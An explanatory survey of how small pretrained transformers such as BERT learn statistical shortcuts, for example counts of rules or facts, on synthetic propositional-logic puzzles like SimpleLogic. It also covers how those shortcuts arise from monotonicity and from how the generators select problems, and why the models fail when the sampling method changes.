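# Statistical shortcuts in training data and logical generalisation in small pretrained models

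## What is a statistical shortcut in a logic problem?

A statistical shortcut is a property of a problem that correlates with the correct answer but isn't part of the reasoning that determines it. One example in logic problems is the number of rules. More rules mean more ways to prove something, so a language model that has learned to associate long lists of rules with the answer "true" will do better than chance without doing any logic. Researchers have studied these shortcuts mostly in small language models trained on artificial puzzles in simple English. Reliance on shortcuts is one explanation for why such a model can answer almost every puzzle that resembles its training set but fail on puzzles that follow the same logic and were generated by a different procedure.

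The same thing happens with ordinary language, where it is easier to see. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to label the hypothesis as true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The correct label therefore depends on the premise. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, gave a small model called ELECTRA-Small only the hypotheses from a standard collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs. It chose the right label 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and 89.4 per cent for the same model with both sentences.

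The cues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Someone who has to contradict "A boy in a large pool" will often negate it and write "Nobody is in a pool". The words "nobody is" appear 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always under the contradiction label. Entailed hypotheses tend to be more general than their premises, so a dog running in a field becomes an animal outside.

The 61.6 per cent measures how much the hypothesis alone reveals about the label, not how far a model that sees both sentences relies on that information. Román Jaimes tried to test this reliance by having larger language models rewrite premises so that an unchanged hypothesis took a different label. The two-sentence model labelled 81.6 per cent of the resulting examples correctly but got both halves of a pair right only 63.5 per cent of the time. Román Jaimes takes this as a sign that the model is often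 right for the wrong reasons. That interpretation puts slightly too much weight on the pair score, because errors that fell independently at the same rate would still leave both halves correct in only about 67 per cent of pairs (0.816 squared). The drop in accuracy from 89.4 to 81.6 per cent is stronger evidence, though unfamiliar machine-written premises could account for some of it.

### Small pretrained models

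The models in the logic experiments are transformers, a type of neural network whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They are trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabelled text. For *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a corpus of books and English Wikipedia containing about 3.3 billion words. They hid 15 per cent of the word pieces and trained the model to restore them from the context on both sides. The second stage, fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained parameters and adjusts all of them on labelled examples of one task.

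A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed set. To make one out of BERT, Devlin and colleagues place a special marker in front of every input. The network computes a list of 768 numbers for that marker, which summarises the whole text, and one new layer turns the list into a score for each label. With two labels, true and false, the new layer has 1,536 weights; the other 110 million or so parameters come from pretraining. During fine-tuning, the only feedback is whether the label was right. Learning any regularity that predicts the label will therefore reduce the training error, whether that regularity is a law of logic or an accident of how the puzzles were generated.

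"Small" here means roughly the size of BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Two other models, T5 and BART, recur in this literature. Both join an encoder that reads the input to a decoder that writes the output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, whose encoder and decoder are each about as large as BERT-base, for a total of some 220 million parameters. BART has six layers in each part and, according to Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *BART*, roughly 10 per cent more parameters than a BERT of equivalent size. They pretrained it to reconstruct documents they had corrupted. Because T5 and BART write text, researchers can also train them to produce the steps of a proof, which a plain BERT classifier cannot do.

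BERT-base was not considered small in 2018, when Devlin and colleagues chose its size to match OpenAI's GPT, but it is now. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (2026) uses two T5 models for its experiments on syllogisms because they are small and use few resources. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of 1.7 billion parameters, about fifteen times the size of BERT-base, on puzzles of the kind described below. GPT-5 answered all the puzzles correctly with no fine-tuning. A finding about BERT-base is evidence only about models of that size until someone repeats it on larger ones.

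### Facts, rules and queries

The puzzles use a fragment of propositional logic, which deals with whole statements and the connections between them. Each statement is a letter, here called a predicate, that is either true or false. A rule, also called a definite clause, has the form "if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then B", written A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B. A fact is a rule with no conditions (n = 0), so B holds. A predicate is provable if it is a fact, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all provable. A problem consists of facts, rules and a query, which is the predicate to decide. The problem's label is True if the query is provable and False otherwise.

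Take two facts, B and C, and three rules:

- A and B give D
- B gives E
- B and C give F

Forward chaining is the standard procedure for finding everything that follows from a set of facts and rules. It starts from the facts and goes through the rules in rounds, each time adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions it has already proved. In the first round, it proves E from B, and F from B and C. It can't prove D, because the rule for D requires both A and B, and A hasn't been proved. The second round adds nothing, so the procedure stops with proofs of B, C, E and F. It can't prove A because A is not among the facts and no rule leads to it, and without A it can't prove D.

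The query F therefore has the label True, and the query D has the label False. False here means only that the facts and rules do not prove the query, a convention that Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) describe in *Reasoning in Transformers* as the closed-world assumption. The problem cannot refute D, because definite clauses cannot express "not". Other logic tasks do not use this assumption. *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, for instance, uses three labels, True, False and Unknown, and under such a scheme D would be Unknown.

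Restricting the problems to definite clauses makes them easy for a computer to solve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, use this restriction because reasoning in full propositional logic is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. With definite clauses, each round of forward chaining either proves something new or ends the search, so a problem with thirty predicates takes at most thirty rounds.

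Reasoning depth is the length of the chain of rules needed to reach the answer. For a provable query, Zhang and colleagues define it as the depth of the shallowest proof tree. B is a fact, so its depth is 0, while E and F have depth 1. An unprovable query has no proof, so they find the depth of the shallowest failing branch in each possible proof tree and take the largest of these values. D has only one possible tree, which fails at A, one rule back, so D has depth 1.

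Studies describe depth differently. Enström and colleagues describe it for provable queries as the minimum number of rule applications, which equals the number of levels in the proof when the proof is a single chain, but not when it forks. Suppose the example had a fourth rule, "E and F give G". A proof of G would apply three rules but be only two levels deep, and forward chaining would reach G in its second round.

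### The SimpleLogic format

Zhang and colleagues used these ingredients to define SimpleLogic, a class of short English puzzles that most of the later experiments build on. A SimpleLogic problem has between 5 and 30 predicates and at most four times as many rules as predicates. Each rule has one to three conditions. The number of facts ranges from one to the number of predicates, and the reasoning depth ranges from 0 to 6.

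The predicates are adjectives from a fixed list of 150, and every puzzle is about someone called Alice. If modern, nervous, elegant, perfect, talkative and courageous replace the letters A to F, the example becomes: "If modern and nervous, then perfect. If nervous, then talkative. If nervous and elegant, then courageous. Alice is nervous. Alice is elegant. Query: Alice is courageous?" The answer is True. The adjectives' English meanings don't matter, because the generator picks them at random and can produce rules such as "If tender, then hypocritical." Since the wording of SimpleLogic puzzles follows one template and general knowledge doesn't help, any shortcut must lie in the structure of the problem rather than in a verbal cue like "nobody is".

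Most of the puzzles are much longer than this one. One that Zhang and colleagues print has 66 rules and three facts, that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The query is whether she is dull. Three of the rules are enough to answer it (lonely gives tame, tame gives friendly, and friendly gives dull), and the other 63 can be ignored.

A False label takes more work to establish. In another of the printed puzzles, the only fact is that Alice is frail, and the query is whether she is disgusted. Forward chaining derives only that she is helpless, broad-minded, impatient and long. One rule concludes disgusted from frail, long and fancy, but fancy cannot be derived. The conditions of the other two rules that conclude disgusted are not met either. The only way to be sure of this is to keep applying the rules until they add no new facts.

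### Statistics that predict the label

A statistic of a problem is anything one can compute from it, such as its number of rules or of facts. Zhang and colleagues call a statistic a statistical feature if it correlates strongly with the label. In symbols, let X(e) be the value of the statistic for a problem e from some collection. If the collection has about as many True labels as False ones, X is a statistical feature when

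Pr(label = True | X(e) = x)

lies well away from one half for a good share of the values x. In one of their collections, for example, well over half of the problems with more than 40 rules have the label True.

The correlation holds across the collection of problems but doesn't determine the label of any single one. The A-to-F example has three rules and two facts, and its label is True when the query is F and False when the query is D. A model that used only these counts would give both queries the same answer and get one wrong. Over thousands of problems, it could still do better than chance.

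A statistic is a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the proof procedure never uses it. For example, a query that appears among the facts is certain to be True, but checking for this is the first step of the procedure, so a model that does it is reasoning correctly. Logic differs in this way from most other language tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of sentiment analysis, where a model is supposed to learn that the word "happy" goes with a positive review, because the task is about such correlations.

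### Why changing the sampling method is a fair test

A shortcut that works on the training problems will work equally well on an in-distribution test, where the problems are new but generated by the same procedure. A high score on such a test could therefore come from sound reasoning or from a good shortcut. Distinguishing the two requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses problems from a different source, where the correlation the shortcut relies on may be weaker or take another form.

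Out-of-distribution tests can often be criticised for requiring something the model had no chance to learn. Roy and colleagues trained on puzzles of depth 0 to 7 and tested at depths up to 11, and in a second test they replaced the adjectives with random strings of characters. A model could fail these tests because it relied on a shortcut, because it learned a sound method but cannot carry out enough steps, or because it has trouble reading the strings.

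Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this by changing only how they sample. One of their methods draws the rules first and then computes the label, while the other fixes the truth values first and then draws rules to fit. Both stay within SimpleLogic and use the same template, adjectives and limits on size and depth. Either can produce any problem in the format, and Zhang and colleagues show both producing the A-to-F example. The correct answer is the same in both cases, since D is unprovable from those facts and rules regardless of who wrote them or in what order. A model that had learned to apply the rules exactly would score 100 per cent on both kinds of sample.

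So a clear drop in accuracy between the two shows that the model has not learned the rules exactly, but not what it learned instead. Even if a sampling method can produce every problem, some problems may be so rare that a training set contains almost none of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if problems were drawn uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic problems, more than 99.99 per cent would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. A model trained on those draws would almost never see a problem with three rules, and if it then failed on one, the lack of similar training examples would explain the failure just as well as a shortcut would. To show that a particular cue caused a failure, an experimenter has to change that cue in the training data and keep everything else the same.

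## Can a small pretrained model represent the rules, and does it learn them?

Zhang and colleagues worked out parameters that let BERT solve every problem in the SimpleLogic format, so the model can represent the rules. If no parameters could carry out forward chaining, fine-tuning could find nothing better than a shortcut, and cleaning up the training data would be pointless. When they fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained BERT-base on SimpleLogic problems, however, it did well on problems drawn the same way as its training set and much less well on others.

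### Forward chaining written into BERT's weights

Their Theorem 1 states that, for a BERT with n layers, there is a set of parameters that solves every SimpleLogic problem requiring at most n − 2 reasoning steps. BERT-base has 12 layers, which allows 10 steps, and the deepest SimpleLogic problems need only 6.

The proof consists of instructions for setting the model's parameters, which Zhang and colleagues give in an appendix to the preprint. The first layer parses the text, the last reads out the answer, and each layer in between performs one round of forward chaining.

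A transformer layer receives a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base) for each position in the text and processes them in two stages. In the attention stage, components called attention heads compare positions and copy numbers from those that match best. In the feed-forward stage, the layer does a small calculation at each position separately. The construction uses attention to look up whether a rule's conditions hold, and the feed-forward stage to work out whether its conclusion follows.

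Parsing turns each rule into a list with four slots of 64 numbers, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. The remaining 512 numbers are zero. The last number in each slot is the predicate's truth value, which is 1 once the network has proved the predicate and 0 until then. The other numbers in the slot are a code that identifies the predicate. Zhang and colleagues generate the codes at random and check that they are different enough. The dot product of a code with itself is 1, and with any other code it must be below 0.5. They find a suitable set within 200 tries.

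The rest of the puzzle goes into the same format:

- A rule with fewer than three conditions gets dummy conditions that are always true.
- The fact B becomes the rule "True gives B".
- The query F becomes "F gives F", stored at the marker in front of the input, where BERT's classifier reads its answer.
- Each predicate P that appears as a condition also gets a dummy rule, "False gives P". Without it, a condition that no rule concludes would have nothing to match, and attention would copy the truth value of some other predicate.

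Each reasoning layer has three attention heads, one for each condition slot. A head compares the predicate in its slot with the conclusion of every rule and gives each comparison a score. With β standing for a large constant, the scores are:

- at most 3β/4 if the conclusion is a different predicate
- β if it is the same predicate, not yet proved
- 5β/4 if it is the same predicate, already proved

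Attention exponentiates these scores to get weights, so a large β puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. The head therefore returns a number between 0.8 and 1 if some rule has already proved the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 if none has.

The feed-forward stage adds up the three returned numbers. Calling the sum s, it sets the truth value of the conclusion to

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

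which is 0 when s is 2.3 or less and 1 when s is 2.4 or more. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4. Two proved conditions and an unproved one add up to at most 2.2. The formula therefore computes "and": the conclusion becomes true only if all the conditions are. The layer then resets the condition values to zero, ready for the next round.

In the earlier example, B and C are facts. For the rule "B and C give F", the heads return values near 1 for B, C and the dummy condition, so F becomes true. For "A and B give D", the head assigned to A finds only the dummy rule "False gives A" and returns a value near 0. The three values sum to about 2, so D stays at 0. The query's own rule, "F gives F", takes the new value of F one layer later, and the network reads the answer from there.

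Zhang and colleagues programmed this network with the exact architecture of BERT-base. It solved every problem up to depth 10 and used only a small proportion of the available parameters. All the reasoning layers share parameters because forward chaining repeats a single step.

A proof of this kind shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that fine-tuning can find them. The same limit applies to harder problems. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove by construction that a transformer can decide 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, if it writes out its search step by step. They had to study separately what a transformer learns from examples.

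### Where a fixed number of layers runs out

The construction uses one layer for each round of forward chaining. Other methods can follow longer chains of rules with the same number of layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) describes one that merges rules instead of accumulating facts. Suppose A is a fact and the rules are "A gives B", "B gives C", "C gives D" and "D gives E". Forward chaining needs four rounds to reach E. A network that merges neighbouring rules in parallel gets "A gives C" and "C gives E" in one pass and "A gives E" in the next. The number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

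Merging is sound reasoning, so a model that does it is not relying on a shortcut. Merging becomes harder when rules have several conditions, because the number of merged rules can grow exponentially. Vompa and Tammet's results are consistent with this. They trained small transformers from scratch on RP problems, with several measures to discourage shortcuts, and tested them on problems of depth 5. Models with two, four and eight layers scored 84, 92 and 98 per cent when every rule had one condition, and 60, 65 and 90 per cent when every rule had three. Four layers are too few to work through a five-step chain one step at a time, but they are enough to merge the chain if its rules have one condition each.

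For problems of unlimited size, complexity theory sets a limit that no choice of parameters can avoid. A query is provable exactly when the facts and rules contradict its negation. Checking for this contradiction is a case of Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of definite clauses and denials can all be true together. An ordinary computer can solve it in time proportional to the problem's length. But it is also P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and splitting the work into parallel parts is thought to help little.

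A transformer processes its input in parallel, using the same number of layers however long the input is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) show that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if the precision of their internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines TC⁰ as the functions computable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. If P is strictly larger than TC⁰, as is usually assumed, no such transformer solves Horn satisfiability perfectly at every size. Greater precision does not seem to remove this limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) reaches similar conclusions for precision far beyond practical use.

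These limits apply as problems grow, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that a transformer may solve small problems easily. SimpleLogic problems have at most 30 predicates and a maximum depth of 6, well within the capacity of a 12-layer network. If BERT-base fails on them, the cause must be what it learned.

### The "soft reasoner" claim of 2020

Early results suggested that transformers did learn the rules. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, by Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), described transformers trained to answer questions from facts and rules written in English. The models could also handle chains of reasoning longer than any in their training data. Vompa and Tammet credit this paper and a 2021 follow-up with the first empirical demonstration that transformers could act as "soft theorem provers". According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2020 paper and another from that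 year by Talmor and colleagues claim that neural models can learn to emulate the correct reasoning function reliably.

Nearly perfect accuracy on new problems suggested that the network had learned the rules, since it had enough capacity and the puzzles required no outside knowledge. Testing at greater depth was a real attempt to go beyond the training data, but longer problems from the same generator can still carry the same statistical cues as shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on randomly generated problems, as Clark did, and added a second generator.

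### Two ways to generate the same problems

Drawing uniformly from all possible SimpleLogic problems would produce almost nothing but problems of the largest size. Zhang and colleagues wanted a good spread of sizes, so both of their methods choose the size first.

Rule-Priority (RP) leaves the label until last:

1. Choose a number of predicates from 5 to 30 and draw that many adjectives.
2. Choose the number of rules, up to four times the number of predicates, and the number of facts, up to the number of predicates.
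3. Make each rule from one to three random conditions and a random conclusion that is not among them.
4. Draw the facts and the query at random.
5. Run forward chaining to find the label.

Label-Priority (LP) starts from the truth values:

1. Choose the numbers of predicates and rules.
2. Arrange the predicates in levels, with at most half as many levels as predicates.
3. Label each predicate True or False at random.
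4. For each predicate above the bottom level, add a rule that concludes it from one to three predicates in the level below that have the same label.
5. Add random rules to make up the number, but reject any that has only True conditions and a False conclusion.
6. Take the True predicates in the bottom level as the facts, and draw the query at random. Its label is the one from step 3.

LP assigns correct labels without forward chaining. Every True predicate above the bottom level has a rule whose conditions are True predicates one level down, so it can be proved from the facts. No rule has only True conditions and a False conclusion, so forward chaining can never prove a False predicate.

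The two methods can produce the same problems, but RP tends to produce randomly connected rules, while LP tends to produce a hierarchy of rules in which each level supports the next, hidden among random extra rules.

For each method, Zhang and colleagues generated 280,000 problems, 40,000 at each depth from 0 to 6, and split them into training, validation and test sets. They fine-tuned three BERT-base models, one on RP, one on LP and one on a mixture of both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each reasoning depth. In the column headings, the training data come before the arrow and the test data after it. "Both" is the mixture, and LP* is a variant of LP described below.

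| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

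### What happens when the generator changes

Each model does very well on the kind of problem it was trained on. At depth 6, the RP-trained model gets 95.5 per cent of RP problems right but only 57.3 per cent of LP problems, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues call this a drastic failure, which is fair for depths 5 and 6. At depth 3 and below, the model scores at least 96 per cent on LP, so what it learned carries over well to short chains.

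The LP-trained model's accuracy on RP falls much sooner, to 66.9 per cent at depth 1 and 53.0 per cent at depth 2. A shortage of layers can't be the cause, because this model solves 99.0 per cent of LP problems that need six steps. A shortage would also make accuracy on RP keep falling as depth increases, but it rises after depth 2, reaching 69.2 per cent at depth 6. A model that had learned to apply the rules, even with occasional mistakes, would not do worse on two-step problems than on six-step ones.

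Training on both kinds of problem, the obvious remedy, does not make the model reliable on slightly different problems. The third model scores at least 95.6 per cent at every depth on new problems from the mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed LP slightly so that problems tend to contain more alternative proof trees. On this version, called LP*, the model's accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 per cent.

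In LP, the rule that supports a False predicate in the hierarchy has only False conditions. In Vompa and Tammet's rebuilt LP*, that rule can also have True conditions, as long as at least one condition is False. A model that treats a few proved conditions as evidence that the predicate is True will therefore make more mistakes. The extra rules also lead back from higher levels to lower ones, which creates more circular chains.

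Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, and they find no evidence that further enriching the training data would change this. The first conclusion holds if "reason" means applying the rules exactly. The second has much less support because it is based on a single mixture of two generators, tested on a third. A model trained on ten or twenty generators might do better on a new one. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in T5, with near-perfect accuracy on the training distribution and failure on others, so the problem is not limited to BERT.

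The table doesn't show what the models learned instead of the rules. They may have learned to predict the label from the number of rules in each example. Zhang and colleagues tested this separately by training on data in which that number no longer predicted the label.

### Contradictions in fragments of English

Similar failures occur in other kinds of logic. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, gave models sets of sentences such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "No carpenter is a dentist". The models had to decide whether each set was satisfiable, meaning that all its sentences could be true together. An automated theorem prover supplied the labels. They fine-tuned three pretrained models, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELECTRA, on 60,000 sets for each of five fragments of English, which differed in the grammatical constructions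 they allowed.

Average accuracy on new sets of the same size ranged from 74 to 94 per cent and had little to do with how hard the fragments are in theory. It was 76 per cent for the simplest fragment, which adds expressions such as "non-artist" to Aristotle's syllogisms, but 94 per cent for a fragment with relative clauses, such as "every artist who is a dentist", where deciding satisfiability is P-complete and so presumably harder.

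Most random contradictions had short proofs, so Schlegel and colleagues sorted the contradictory sets by the number of lines in the theorem prover's proof. Models trained on ordinary random data recognised contradictions with proofs of at most 12 lines more often than those with proofs of at least 42 lines, by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap reversed when they trained models only on contradictions with long proofs, which suggests that it did not arise simply because long proofs are harder. In the simplest fragment, these models recognised 100 per cent of contradictions with long proofs and 68 per cent of those with short ones. In the fragment with relative clauses, the figures were 99 and 33 per cent. Schlegel and colleagues compare the models to a bad student of logic who learns the proofs and not the principles behind them.

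The score of 100 per cent should be interpreted with some caution, because the same models labelled only 57 per cent of satisfiable sets correctly in the simplest fragment. They labelled too many satisfiable sets as contradictory, and this bias inflates any score based on contradictory sets alone. It can't explain the low scores on short proofs, which it would also raise.

Schlegel and colleagues also built contradictory sets of sentences from chains of a chosen length. A chain of length two, for instance, consists of "all p are q", "all q are s" and "some p are not s". They reversed one of the implications to make a satisfiable counterpart that looked similar on the surface. RoBERTa, trained on chains of length two to six, scored 96 per cent on a test set with chains of up to ten. It scored 54 per cent on random sets from the same fragment, even though the constructed data covered every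 pattern of contradiction possible in that fragment. As with RP and LP, high accuracy on data from one generator did not transfer to data from another.

Negation may be a separate difficulty. In *Logic Satisfiability as a Probe for Inductive Biases in Neural Networks* (2025), standard transformers could not handle even the simplest sentences that applied "not" to another logical operator if that combination was missing from the training data. The networks apparently had to learn negation separately for each operator. SimpleLogic has no negation, so BERT's failures there must have another cause.

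### Contradictions that involve numbers

In *Unravelling the Logic*, Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues (2025) added numbers to the task. For example, if at most 25 doctors are artists and at most 35 people who aren't doctors are artists, there are at most 60 artists, so it can't also be true that at least 100 engineers are artists. They translated each set of sentences into inequalities and used a solver to find the label. The training set contained 130,000 problems, each with 5 to 12 professions and numbers from 10 to 50.

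The two main models are Flan-T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters, and Gemma-2b, with about 2 billion. The table shows their accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning, first on problems like those in training and then on problems changed in various ways.

| Test problems | Flan-T5-XL | Gemma-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| Other professions | 86.5 | 79.6 |
| Symbols such as P_1 for professions | 73.9 | 50.6 |
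| Numbers from 100 to 500 | 85.3 | 79.1 |
| Numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 | 83.5 | 76.2 |
| Numbers from 100 to 5,000 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| 13 to 16 professions | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 72.1 | 68.6 |

Madusanka and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the first digit when comparing numbers. Accuracy drops by only a few points when all the numbers are between 100 and 500, but by more than ten when they run from 100 to 5,000. Comparing first digits correctly puts 40 above 30, within the training range, and 400 above 300, but it wrongly puts 400 above 3,000. They did not test this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why mixing three- and four-digit numbers lowers accuracy more than just using larger numbers.

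The irrelevant sentences came from a separate problem about other professions and did not change the correct answer. Flan-T5-XL still lost 17 points. Longer inputs explain only a small part of this drop, because the model scored 73.4 per cent on problems no longer than those in training. These drops are smaller than BERT's on LP. All the results except Gemma-2b's score on symbols remain well above chance, which suggests that the models had learned something useful about the task.

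Larger models were much more accurate on the kind of problem they were trained on. Flan-T5-base, with 220 million parameters, reached only 58.4 per cent, and Flan-T5-large, with 770 million, reached 72.2 per cent. According to Madusanka and colleagues, all three sizes had similar weaknesses on the changed problems. But the smallest model's results there are poor evidence about generalisation, because it had barely learned the original task.

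### Modus ponens with the counts held equal

*A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models* (Pirozelli and Cozman, 2025) reduces the task to a single rule of inference: from p and "p implies q", conclude q. Each problem is a string of letters that gives a starting fact, a shuffled list of one-condition rules and a final fact. A level-2 problem is labelled True if the rules allow two steps from the starting fact and False if they allow only one. For example, one False problem starts from m and has the rules m → y, w → o, o → g, g → s, s → j and k → q. The first step leads to y, and no rule starts from y.

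The design removes the simplest kind of shortcut. True and False problems have the same number of rules, the same number of facts, and the same number of letters that appear only as conditions or only as conclusions, so none of these counts can predict the label.

Pirozelli and Cozman trained small BERT-style networks on 900,000 level-2 problems. Unlike BERT-base and the other fine-tuned models above, these had no pretraining. Most reached over 99 per cent accuracy, and even a single layer was enough if it had 48 attention heads. In a further test, the networks trained only on problems without the letter p and were then tested on problems containing it. The best networks reached 93 per cent. Pirozelli and Cozman take this as evidence that the networks had not learned a general method, but the test is harsh because the networks had no examples from which to learn how to read the letter p,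 and 93 per cent is a high score under those conditions.

Level-3 problems, which require one more step, give stronger evidence. The networks learned their training problems almost perfectly but failed on new ones from the same generator, regardless of the number of layers or the training settings, and even after up to 10,000 passes through the data. Pirozelli and Cozman think the networks store which pairs of rules fit together and check the input against those pairs, instead of following the chain step by step. They estimate that a two-step problem requires at least 422,500 combinations, which a network might be able to store in compressed form, and that a three-step problem requires about 274 million.

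The level-3 networks failed differently from BERT on SimpleLogic. BERT's method worked on new problems from the same generator, as a statistical shortcut does, but the level-3 networks could not solve new problems even from their own generator. With the obvious counts removed, they memorised their training problems without learning the rule.

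## Where do the shortcuts in logic datasets come from?

Some shortcuts come from the program that generates the puzzles, and a better generator can avoid them. Others follow from logic itself and turn up in almost any dataset unless its makers filter them out.

### Why problems with more rules are more often True

Whatever follows from a set of facts and rules still follows after more are added, because everything the original proof used is still there. Logicians call this property the monotonicity of entailment.

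Given the facts B and C and the rules "A and B give D", "B gives E" and "B and C give F", four of the six predicates are provable. Adding the rule "B gives A" makes A provable, and A and B then prove D, so all six are provable. If the generator picks its query at random from the six, the added rule raises the chance of a True label from 67 to 100 per cent, and no additional rule could have lowered it.

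Suppose a generator fixes the predicates and facts, then draws rules at random, one at a time. Each new rule either enlarges the set of provable predicates or leaves it unchanged. Problems with 41 rules therefore have, on average, at least as many provable predicates as problems with 40, so a random query is at least as likely to be True.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in RP. Of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules, 49.9 per cent have the label True. Beyond 40 rules the share is well over half. Among the 2,322 problems with 80 rules it is 92.7 per cent, so a model could get that share of them right by always answering True.

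The increase need not be perfectly steady, because RP mixes problems of different sizes. In a problem with forty rules, each predicate is the conclusion of four rules on average if there are ten predicates, but only 1.3 if there are thirty.

Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they expect the pattern in any dataset that is not adversarially constructed, on the grounds that their argument "assumes nothing about data distributions". Monotonicity is a theorem about adding a rule to a given problem. To infer a correlation across a dataset from it, one must also assume that the generator adds rules without regard to the label. RP meets this condition, but LP does not, because it rejects rules that would change a label it has already assigned.

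### Facts and branching factor

A fact is a rule with no conditions, so the same argument applies to the number of facts. Adding the fact A to the example also makes all six predicates provable. Facts also have a more direct effect, because the query may be one of them. If 15 of 20 predicates are facts, a random query has a 75 per cent chance of being True before anyone applies a rule. In RP, 90.8 per cent of problems with 15 facts are True.

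The length of the rules matters as well. "A gives D" needs one proved condition and "A, B and C give D" needs three, so the longer rule is less likely to apply. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a statistic called the branching factor:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) ÷ (number of facts + number of rules)

The length of a rule here is the number of predicates in it, including the conclusion. The three rules in the example have lengths 3, 2 and 3, for a total of 8. The example also has two facts, so the branching factor is (2 + 8) ÷ (2 + 3) = 2.0.

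Zhang and colleagues must be counting the conclusion as part of a rule's length, although they do not say so outright. They mention problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a branching factor of about 2.7, which works out to an average rule length of about 3.1. No SimpleLogic rule has more than three conditions, so the average could not exceed three if they counted only conditions.

In RP, the share of True labels falls as the branching factor rises, as Zhang and colleagues predicted. But the statistic measures more than the length of the rules. Writing L for the average rule length, r for the number of rules and f for the number of facts, the formula becomes

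branching factor = 1 + (L − 1) × r ÷ (f + r)

Longer rules raise the branching factor and make proofs harder. Adding rules of average length also raises it but makes proofs easier. Its relation to the label therefore depends on whether rule length or the number of rules varies more in the dataset. Vompa and Tammet generated their own RP problems, with equal numbers of True and False labels at each depth, and found a weak correlation in the opposite direction (0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1). The branching factor is therefore a much less reliable cue than the number of rules.

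### Why a cue fails when the sampling changes

For problems with 30 predicates, Zhang and colleagues plotted the share of True labels against the number of rules under RP, LP and uniform sampling. The share rises in all three, but along different curves. A model fine-tuned on RP can learn only the RP curve. If, for example, the share passed one half at 40 rules in the training data but at 70 in the test data, a model that switches to True at 40 would get most test problems with 50 or 60 rules wrong, even though the share rises with the number of rules in both datasets.

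The number of facts can be even more misleading, because Vompa and Tammet found that its correlation with the label is 0.12 in RP but −0.17 in LP. If a model learned from RP to treat many facts as a sign of True, that cue would hurt its accuracy on LP.

Zhang and colleagues attribute BERT's failure to generalise to these differences. They show that a model relying on such cues would lose accuracy, but not how much of the loss each cue causes. The rule count alone is unlikely to explain accuracy close to chance, because it correlates with the label in the same direction in RP and LP and would still help somewhat.

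### Cues that come from the generator

Zhang and colleagues found that the total number of rules in an LP problem predicts whether the query is True, and so did Vompa and Tammet. The most likely cause is that both teams select problems by reasoning depth after generating them. Before that selection, the number of rules should be almost unrelated to the query's label, because LP fixes every label at random before it draws any rules.

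Dataset generators have to select problems because random rules rarely produce long proofs. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of problems falls exponentially as proof depth increases. This happened even when every problem had 30 predicates, 30 rules and three facts, so the decline does not come from mixing small problems with large ones. To get as many problems at depth 6 as at depth 1, a generator has to discard most of the shallow ones, which can change how other properties of the problems relate to the label.

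A provable query has the same depth whether one measures forwards from the facts or backwards from the query, because the shortest chain between them is the same. For an unprovable query, the two depths can be very different. Take the single fact B, the rules "G gives H", "H gives I" and "I gives J", and the query J. A backward search for a proof of J goes to I, then H and finally G, where it fails, so the depth is 3. Forward chaining stops immediately, because no rule applies to B.

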